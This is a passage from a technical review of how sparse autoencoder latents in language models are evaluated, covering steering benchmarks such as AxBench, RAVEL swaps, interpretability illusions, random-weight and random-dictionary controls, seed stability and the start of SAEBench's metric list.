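*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports a large comparison that meets several of these conditions. The researchers used versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B trained to follow instructions, with SAEs for two layers of each model from Gemma Scope, a public collection. For each of the four layers, they sampled 500 target concepts from the automatically written labels on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE latents.

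For each concept, the model answered ten ordinary instructions at 14 strengths. The researchers chose the best strength on five of the instructions and scored the answers to the other five. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($C$), how well it followed the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it was ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

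Each answer's score is the harmonic mean of its three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1, for example, give 1.2. Scores above zero range from 1 to 2, so the SAEs' average of 0.165 means that between 8% and 17% of their answers were rated above zero on all three.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in text, using the AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. These are the averages over the four layers:

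| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept in labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
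| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

A direction that is good for detecting a concept is not always good for producing it. The simple difference between averages steered better than the SAEs on roughly 60% of concepts. The SAEs steered better than linear probes, although the probes were among the best detectors. Using labelled examples to choose a different latent for each concept raised the SAEs' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

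The low steering score is less clear as evidence about the latents themselves. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it partly reflects poor labels, since automatic labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. For the 2B model, they also used SAEs trained on the version without instruction training. Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting is a hard baseline to match because developers train these models specifically to respond to prompts. Their objection doesn't matter to someone who wants to control a model and can prompt it, but a researcher testing whether a latent has the effect its label predicts doesn't need steering to beat prompting. The most relevant result for that researcher is that steering with a randomly sampled, automatically labelled latent usually failed to produce a good answer containing the concept.

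### Selecting latents by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues argued that AxBench had used the wrong latents. They distinguish latents that mainly respond to patterns in the input from latents that mainly promote particular tokens in the output. To tell them apart, they multiply a latent's direction by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores, and list the 20 tokens with the highest scores. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. To get the output score, they run the model on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,"), greatly amplify the latent, and find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens. If this token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, they calculate

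$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p,$$

and the output score is the increase in $P$ that the amplification causes. A latent that makes one of its tokens very likely scores close to 1.

They measured both scores for 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Few latents scored high on both. The "primary" latent had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the "hair" latent had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

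On AxBench, dropping latents with output scores below 0.1 improved the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, as Arad and colleagues reran it | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, low output scores removed | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a twofold to threefold improvement, but much of it appeared before they selected any features. Compared with their own rerun, selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They suggest the rest may come from different instructions or an unstable judge. If so, score differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between AxBench papers may mean little.

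The filtered average also covers only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the figures for LoRA and ReFT-r1 cover every concept. Keeping only the latents most likely to steer helps someone who needs a few that work, but it removes many of the failures before the test begins, so the filtered average can't show that labels generally predict effects.

Jørgensen and Hansen tried to fix the labels instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents in Gemma 2 9B that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum and chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On several forums, the steering scores were about as high as the published score for LoRA, although prompting still did better. Their method worked on both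 layer 17 and layer 32, although they had tuned it only on layer 32.

Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered by output score, but removing this filter lowered the results only modestly. This is some of the best evidence that a label based on activity can predict a causal effect, and it conflicts with Arad and colleagues' claim that activity has little value for finding latents that steer. The findings probably differ because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the closest matches to common, broad topics, so their results apply to the best-labelled latents, not typical ones. The comparison with LoRA is also loose, because the LoRA score was measured on different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, which suggests that these concepts were easier.

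The latents most strongly associated with a behaviour may not be the best ones for steering it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing them is suboptimal across several tasks and steering methods. Latents whose directions are close to that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well. The paper suggests that one feature is split across several latents, so testing only the top latent may underestimate what the dictionary can do.

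### Whether legibility predicts steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more legible latents are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured legibility by averaging the detection scores of 1,000 latents per SAE. They measured steering by applying the AxBench method to 100 latents per SAE, with six steering strengths instead of 14.

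Kendall's $\tau$ between the two rankings was 0.298, with a 95% range of 0.16 to 0.42. This statistic is the share of pairs of SAEs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the more legible of two SAEs was therefore also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, where about 50 latents were active per token and $\tau$ was 0.54. It was −0.22 at about 520 active latents and −0.05 at about 820, though with only 15 SAEs at each level, neither differs clearly from zero. Jørgensen and Hansen, by contrast, found that sparsity made little difference to steering once they had chosen latents with their own method.

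Each data point in the study is an average over a whole dictionary. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether a legible latent steers better than an illegible one in the same dictionary. It could be zero across dictionaries even if legible latents steered much better within each one.

Wang and colleagues also propose selecting latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 when they selected by output score. Across the three models, the new method's average scores were 41%, 37% and 13% higher than with selection by output score, or about 30% higher on average. The researchers report 52.52%, which may be the average of the percentages for individual SAEs. Some of the gain may arise because they tried several groups of latents for each SAE and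 kept the group that steered best.

The paper also claims that the link between legibility and steering disappears among the selected latents. But its $\tau$ of −0.069 measures how legibility relates to the *percentage improvement* from selection, not to the steering score afterwards. An SAE that rises from 0.05 to 0.15 improves by 200%, while one that rises from 0.30 to 0.45 improves by 50% but still has a much higher score. So the result shows that legibility doesn't predict which SAEs improve most in percentage terms, and it doesn't undermine the evidence for a weak positive link between legibility and steering.

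### Steering one concept and changing others

If steering towards science also made a model's sentences more positive, AxBench would miss this unless it damaged the answer. Mueller and colleagues looked for such side effects using artificial sentences with four known properties: active or passive voice, past or present tense, sentiment, and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

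The latents looked well separated when judged by correlation. Most were informative about only one concept, although each concept was spread over many latents. The researchers therefore expected steering a latent to affect, at most, the concept it was informative about.

To test this, they took the latent most correlated with each concept, set it to five times its maximum, and added the reconstruction error back. They then used probes on the model's final layer to measure the change $\Delta$ in the log-odds of every concept. Selectivity compares the effect on the target with all the effects on other concepts:

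$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{target}}|}{\sum_{j \,\neq\, \text{target}} |\Delta_j|}$$

If steering a science latent changes the log-odds of science by 2, positive sentiment by 1.5, past tense by 1.5 and passive voice by 1, its selectivity is $2/(1.5 + 1.5 + 1) = 0.5$. When the concepts were nearly uncorrelated in the SAEs' training data, average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the SAE and the model. Even the most selective latent scored only 1.01. The denominator adds up the side effects, so a score can be below 1 even if each side effect is smaller than the intended effect. At 0.25, the side effects together were four times as large as the effect on the target.

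When the researchers steered two latents at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects ($R^2$ of at least 0.98), so the latents did not interfere with each other. The side effects came from each latent individually, and a test for interactions between latents would have missed them.

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only four concepts, on sentences much less varied than ordinary text. Setting a latent to five times its maximum is also a large change, and some of the side effects may be general disruption that a random change of the same size would cause too. The probes measure the model's final activations, not the text it writes. The study is still a clear counterexample to the idea that latents with separate correlations must have separate effects.

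### Swapping values between inputs

A swap is less artificial than steering because the new value comes from a real input. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used swaps to test whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, from its other attributes. Their dataset has five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities and 928 Nobel laureates. They tested Llama 2 7B only on questions it normally answers correctly.

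To test a set of latents that supposedly represents a city's country, a researcher runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and records the latents' values at the city's name. She then runs "Paris is in the country of" and replaces the values at "Paris" with the ones recorded for Tokyo. If the model now outputs "Japan" instead of "France", the latents carry the country. She makes the same swap in "People in Paris speak". If the model still outputs "French", the latents don't carry the language.

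The cause score is the share of trials in which the target attribute changes to that of the other city. The isolation score is the share of trials in which each other attribute stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is the average of the two. For example, if the target attribute is the country and it changes in 80% of trials, while the language stays the same in 70%, the continent in 30% and the time zone in 60%, the cause score is 80%, the isolation score is 53% and the overall score is 67%.

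An edit that changes nothing would have a cause score of 0% and an isolation score of 100%, so its overall score would be 50%. SAE latents scored 48.6% on entities that the researchers hadn't used to choose the latents. Replacing the whole activation scored 40.5%. The best method scored 60.1%, but it learned its directions by training on the results of swaps, with a penalty for changing other attributes. It is therefore important to report cause and isolation separately, because a method that works moderately well can have the same average as one that barely changes anything.

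SAEs are also at a disadvantage in this test because a swap through an SAE's decoder adds reconstruction error, which can change answers that should stay the same. The other methods rotate the activation or select parts of it, which loses no information. Huang and colleagues warn that the larger the reconstruction error, the less faithful the method is to the model.

A low isolation score could also reflect links between attributes in the model's own knowledge. Changing a European city's country to Japan also implies a change of continent, and all the supervised methods struggled to separate a city's country from its language. Swapping more of the activation generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score, so researchers should also report how many latents they swapped.

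*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, includes a version of RAVEL that trains a mask to choose which latents to transfer from Tokyo to Paris, instead of choosing them by labels or correlations. The result shows what the best set of latents can do, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted their effects from descriptions.

### From "steering works" to "the model uses this"

Successful steering is weak evidence that a model uses a latent, because steering may set the latent to a value it never takes in normal use. If a model's output depends on a number that is always zero on real text, changing that number will change the output, even though the model never uses it to distinguish between inputs.

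Swapping seems to solve this problem, because a number that is zero on both inputs gives the researcher nothing to transfer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap along a single direction can still mislead. They start with a direction $v$ of length one and two inputs with activations $x_A$ and $x_B$, and give the second activation the first one's value along $v$:

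$$x_B' = x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\,v$$

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first differs between inputs A and B, but later layers ignore it. The output equals the second entry, which is zero on both inputs. For example, let $x_A = (1, 0)$ and $x_B = (-1, 0)$. Replacing either entry of $x_B$ with its value from $x_A$ leaves the output at 0. But the components of $x_A$ and $x_B$ along the diagonal direction $v = (0.71, 0.71)$ are 0.71 and −0.71. Replacing the component of $x_B$ with that of $x_A$ therefore adds $1.41 \times (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1)$ to $x_B$, which gives $(0, 1)$ and changes the output from 0 to 1. This happens because $v$ includes both entries, so the swap turns a difference in the first entry into a change in the second. In the unedited model, the difference between the two activations has no effect on the output, which is 0 for both inputs.

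The researchers found such a case in a language model that had to work out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. They searched for directions whose swaps change the answer and found one among the neurons of a layer that, according to an earlier analysis, contributes almost nothing to the task. They argue that most such layers between two communicating parts of a model probably contain similar directions. They don't reject swapping in general, because the same method also found a direction in another part of the model that passed further checks of its role. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem.

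In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a representation. One can also describe the example's activation by its values along the two diagonals, $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$. Both values differ between the inputs and both affect the output, but their effects cancel. On this description, the swap changed a real variable but not the one that normally cancels its effect. Makelov and colleagues recognise that the two descriptions are equivalent, but find it implausible that so many layers would contain variables that cancel perfectly. Under either description,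 the layer does nothing to distinguish the two inputs in the unedited model, so the swap alone is not evidence that it does.

A researcher can check for this by also swapping the layer's whole activation. In the example, this replaces $(-1, 0)$ with $(1, 0)$ and the output stays at zero. If swapping one direction has a large effect and swapping everything has none, the direction's effect probably depends on breaking a balance that normally holds in the model. She can also remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and repeat the swap. In the example, only the second entry remains, and it is the same on both inputs, so the effect disappears.

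SAE latents are probably less exposed to this problem than directions found by searching for causal effects, because a standard SAE learns its directions without using the model's output. But searching thousands of latents for those that steer best, or training a mask to choose them, brings back some of the risk.

A latent can also fail a steering test even though the model uses it. The "primary" latent had almost no output score because amplifying it didn't make the model write "primary". It did make the model write "school", which is a sensible continuation if the latent records that the last word was "primary". For a latent like this, the researcher should predict what the model would do after reading the concept, not that it will name the concept. She could replace "primary" in a sentence with "secondary", restore only the latent's original value, and test whether the model's predictions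 move back towards what they were.

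## Comparing scores with random baselines and known answers

A legibility score of 0.87 means little without knowing what the same test gives when there is nothing to find. If an SAE with random directions scores 0.85, most of the 0.87 comes from the test, the text or the SAE's design. Researchers can estimate this contribution by repeating the whole procedure after randomizing the model or part of the SAE. They can also run the SAE on artificial activations whose features they know.

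Such controls became prominent in work on image classifiers, where a saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues argued in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that a useful map has to depend on the model's weights, because the weights hold everything the model has learned. For example, the gradient of $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so an explanation based on it changes whenever the weights do. The paper's test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some methods, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that didn't depend on the weights or the training data.

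A method can also fail a control because of the task used to test it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that guided backpropagation passes the test on images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. If an image has only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight it, even if the method works.

In 2023, Huben and colleagues used random directions as a control for autointerp scores and found that individual entries of the residual stream were no more legible than random directions. Later researchers have applied random controls to the model and to the SAE.

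### Random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each SAE, a language model described 100 random latents and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The researchers then repeated the process on altered versions of each model:

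| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Step 0 | All the weights, at their values before training |
| Re-randomised | All the weights, redrawn with the mean and variance of the trained ones |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, except for the weights that turn tokens into vectors and final activations into token scores |
| Noise control | The vector for each token, redrawn every time the token occurs |

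In the noise control, the word "papers" gets a new vector each time it appears, so the activations carry no consistent information about the text and fuzzing should score at chance.

On Pythia-6.9B, autointerp scores for the trained model overlapped with those for the versions with random weights, while the noise control stayed near chance. Variance explained was also broadly similar for trained and random weights. The gap in autointerp scores was wider for small models such as Pythia-70M. Loss recovered can't be used for this comparison because a random model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

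The likely explanation is that a random network still gives each token a consistent vector. A latent can therefore respond to "papers" or "trainers", and a judge can easily check a description that names one word. Heap and colleagues measured how much latents depend on single tokens by calculating the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $v$ in the passages that activate it most. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In models with random weights it stayed low, and latents that responded to many different tokens tended to have poor descriptions. Only trained models had latents that were spread over many tokens and still well described.

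Random layers can also preserve structure already in their input. If an input is a sum of a few features, $x = Dz$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. The same few features are active, but their directions have changed. In toy experiments, random networks with a nonlinearity also seemed to make their input sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open how much each effect contributes to their results.

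Other researchers mostly blamed the scoring. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* (the salmon refers to a study that cast doubt on much brain-imaging research), one commenter pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to describe. Another was willing to bet strongly that latents from random networks are much worse than those from real ones. The thread also quotes a control from Anthropic's 2023 work. An SAE trained on a random one-layer model had many single-token latents, but the researchers could make little sense of the others.

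Heap and colleagues largely agree. Their paper was originally titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", and the new title directs the criticism at the metrics instead. They say that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones. Their result is therefore a reason to distrust an average autointerp score, especially one that doesn't separate single-token latents from the rest.

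### Known features in artificial data

In the synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues, each activation was a sum of random directions $f_i$ in 100 dimensions:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i c_i f_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. An average sample contained about 20 features. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so their settings matched the data. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

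In the simpler setting, where every feature was present in 0.6% of samples, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a batch of activations rather than within each one, found 3 of 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

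In the more realistic setting, the most common features appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of these features while explaining about 71% of the variance. TopK explained about as much variance but recovered 43% of the features. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

A rough calculation shows how an SAE can explain so much variance with the wrong directions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, one usually has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given activation. Subtracting the component along it removes $0.35^2$, or about 12%, of the squared length. After 20 such steps, $0.88^{20} \approx 8\%$ remains. So 20 well-chosen directions could explain around 90% of the variance even if all of them were unrelated to the true features. An SAE's encoder selects directions less effectively than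 this, but training can also adjust the directions to fit the data.

The recovery percentages give the rarest features the same weight as the most common ones. If each SAE found exactly the most common features, a recovery rate of 8% would cover about 55% of all feature appearances in the data, and TopK's 43% would cover nearly 99%. TopK therefore missed mainly features that hardly ever appear in the data. That could still matter to someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour, but it is a much milder failure than that of the other three designs.

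The features in these tests were independent of one another, unlike those in real models, but TopK also recovered features best on SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated. On real activations, partly random TopK dictionaries scored about as well as trained ones. This result suggests that the scores don't distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones, and it doesn't show which design finds more of a real model's features. Korznikov and colleagues conclude from it that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the simplified data, but that doesn't follow.

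### Partly random dictionaries

For those experiments on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Alongside the ordinary SAEs, they trained three kinds of baseline. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions while the encoder learns. A soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training adjusts only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents become active.

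They measured legibility by detection on 200 live latents from each dictionary, with equal numbers of active and inactive passages. The trained BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.87. The table gives averages over three random seeds for other measures, all with 160 active latents per token:

| BatchTopK dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
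|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing test picks the latents whose activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how well those latents classify texts. The causal editing test is the version of RAVEL that trains a mask to choose latents.

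Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, so standard scores can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. But their main figures use the best baseline for each measure, which is the soft-frozen decoder for causal editing (0.73) and the frozen decoder for probing (0.69). The soft-frozen decoder was clearly worse at probing, and the frozen decoder was much worse at editing and explained far less of the variance. With JumpReLU, the frozen decoder explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained dictionary, yet one version of it matched the trained dictionary at probing with one latent (0.702 and 0.704).

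### Scores relative to a control

Raw scores can hide how close a control comes, because part of each score is available by chance. It helps to calculate what share of the trained dictionary's gain over chance the control also achieves:

$$\text{share} = \frac{s_{\text{control}} - s_{\text{chance}}}{s_{\text{trained}} - s_{\text{chance}}}$$

Chance is 0.50 for legibility, so the soft-frozen decoder achieves $0.37/0.40$, or about 92%, of the trained dictionary's gain over chance. (It would be 95% with 0.88, the score Korznikov and colleagues give elsewhere.) Only the remaining 8% depends on letting the directions move freely. The same difference looks larger when measured in errors, because training the directions freely cuts them from 13% to 10%, or by nearly a quarter.

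For causal editing, an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.50. The frozen decoder scores 0.55, which is 77% of the trained dictionary's score but only 25% of its gain over that baseline. For probing with one latent, the same decoder achieves 87% of the trained dictionary's gain.

This adjustment also weakens some of the evidence from other layers and models. In a later layer of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK dictionary and the soft-frozen one both scored 0.51 on causal editing. In Llama 3 8B, they scored 0.53 and 0.52. Korznikov and colleagues take these results as a sign that the pattern is general. But the trained dictionaries barely beat an edit that does nothing, so the baselines had almost no gain to match.

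Three seeds are also too few to establish that two scores are equal. In the original layer, the causal editing scores had standard deviations of 0.049 and 0.038, so the true scores could differ by about 0.1 in either direction. Across all the models and layers, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained and in 41 of the 60 comparisons of single-latent probing and causal editing. The baselines came close on several measures, but saying that they matched the trained dictionaries would overstate the results.

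Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three baselines on the same data, use several seeds, and compare the SAE with the baselines on each measure separately. Running a control can change what researchers can claim. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect changes that supervised fine-tuning makes to a model's activations. When the researchers replaced the SAE with a dictionary of random directions of the same size and sparsity, the changes still stood out from the noise between training runs by about 16 standard deviations. They concluded that the changes were real but weren't evidence about the SAE's features. They tried only one random dictionary, but it showed that this result didn't need a trained SAE.

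The same approach can expose a bad metric. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of SAEs for images, compared trained SAEs with an untrained one. The untrained SAE scored higher on CKNNA, an existing measure.

### What a soft-frozen dictionary can learn

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. If $r$ is a latent's random starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it, the latent can move to

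$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u.$$

This vector has length one and a cosine of exactly 0.8 with its starting direction, so it satisfies the constraint. Training can choose $u$ freely, and a component of 0.6 is large. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so even the best of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random start having a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature is less than $10^{-315}$. That practically rules out a latent that points exactly at the feature, but not one with a cosine of 0.6. If four such latents are active together and the rest of each is random and unrelated, the random parts partly cancel, and the sum has a cosine of about 0.83 with the feature. This might help explain the high causal editing score, because the mask can transfer many latents at once.

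They also tried stricter limits, which makes it possible to see how much the learned component matters. The last row is the frozen decoder with the same kind of random start. (The frozen decoder in the earlier table used a better start, with random directions that favoured those along which real activations vary most.)

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest learned component | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
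|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 73% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 69% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0.00 | 43% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little probing and editing change between 0.80 and 0.95. But in the last two rows, allowing a learned component of just 0.31 raises variance explained from 43% to 69% and closes about three quarters of the gap in causal editing. These results suggest that both scores depend on learned directions, but that a fairly small learned component gives most of the benefit. Probing doesn't show the same pattern, so it looks like the weakest evidence that an SAE has learned good directions.

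The soft-frozen decoder is also a poor control for legibility. A detection score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen dictionary's encoder was still trained. The frozen encoder is the relevant control. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained dictionary averaged 0.90. The test can therefore distinguish learned activation patterns from random ones, although some random ones pass.

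Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen baseline because they noticed that, after 5% of the steps in ordinary training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their random starts. They hypothesise that SAEs improve mainly through small adjustments to random directions, but don't claim to have confirmed this.

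### Retraining with a new seed

Training the same SAE again from a different random start can test that hypothesis. Suppose two soft-frozen latents in different dictionaries learn the same feature, each with a component of 0.6 along it. Their random parts are almost at right angles, so the cosine between the two latents is about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. If ordinary SAEs stayed this close to their starts, hardly any latent would have a close match in the other dictionary.

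In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximise the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7. 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% for a larger dictionary of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

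Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so chance explains almost none of this agreement. At least a large minority of latents must therefore move far from their initial directions. The proportion could be lower in the dictionaries Korznikov and colleagues trained, because Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as the dictionary grows and as more latents are active at once.

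Agreement scores also depend on how agreement is defined. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average cosine between each latent and its closest match, the share of latents whose closest match has a cosine above 0.7, and a strict measure like that of Paulo and Belrose. A latent whose match has a decoder cosine of 0.75 but an encoder cosine of 0.6 would count as paired under the second measure but not as shared under the third.

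With nine seeds instead of two, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still appeared in no other dictionary. Some of these were legible. One latent, for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, had a detection score of 0.87, but its match in another dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Latents that appeared in more dictionaries scored higher on average. A single dictionary misses some legible latents that another run would find, so it is hard to regard it as a list of the model's features. Paulo and Belrose regard it as one useful way to divide up the activations.

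Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random starts. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other dictionaries contained a match, and unstable if at most 5% did. They also compared several designs with 16,384 latents each:

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
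|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

For TopK, raising the number of active latents improved reconstruction but reduced agreement. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a sharper drop in another set of dictionaries. About 64% of latents were stable with 64 active at a time and 56% with 128, but almost none were stable with 256.

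In a repeat of the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply, even though SAEs on the random model could still get high autointerp scores. Agreement between seeds therefore showed a difference between the trained and random models that legibility scores could miss.

Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, since two SAEs trained the same way can make the same mistake. JumpReLU was more stable than TopK on GPT-2 but recovered far fewer of the known features in the synthetic tests. The two experiments used very different data, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to treat stability as a substitute for recovery.

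Disagreement between dictionaries is also ambiguous. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents in different dictionaries occupied much the same region of activation space, though their individual directions differed. They reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 features recurred almost every time, but those for the features in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time. An unstable latent may therefore be one of many ways to divide up something real. Individually, though, unstable latents tended to matter less. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for how rarely they were active, still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less.

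Training 96 SAEs takes a lot of compute, but a single run contains some information about which latents will recur. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* combined six statistics from one run to predict stability with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for a latent's frequency alone. A researcher with one dictionary could use such statistics to decide which latents to treat with caution, then train a second dictionary to check the latents her conclusions depend on.

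## Ranking methods on a benchmark suite

Random baselines show how much of a score comes from the test itself. But researchers who propose a new SAE design usually want to show that it beats other trained SAEs, and the margin is often small. For that they have to run the same tests on every design, with the same models and data. The standard suite is *SAEBench*, which Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues released in 2025.

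### The eight metrics

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, P-anneal and Matryoshka. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and their L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. All of them reconstructed a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B or Pythia-160M. The suite has eight metrics:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the SAE's reconstructions, relative to zero ablation |
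| Autointerp | How well a language model can tell from a description which passages activate a latent |
| Sparse probing | How well a few latents classify texts by a known concept |
| RAVEL | Whether swapping latents changes one attribute of an entity and leaves the others alone |
| Feature absorption | How often a general latent stays inactive because more specific latents do its job |
| Unlearning | How much dangerous biology a model forgets when its other knowledge has to stay intact |
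| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier |

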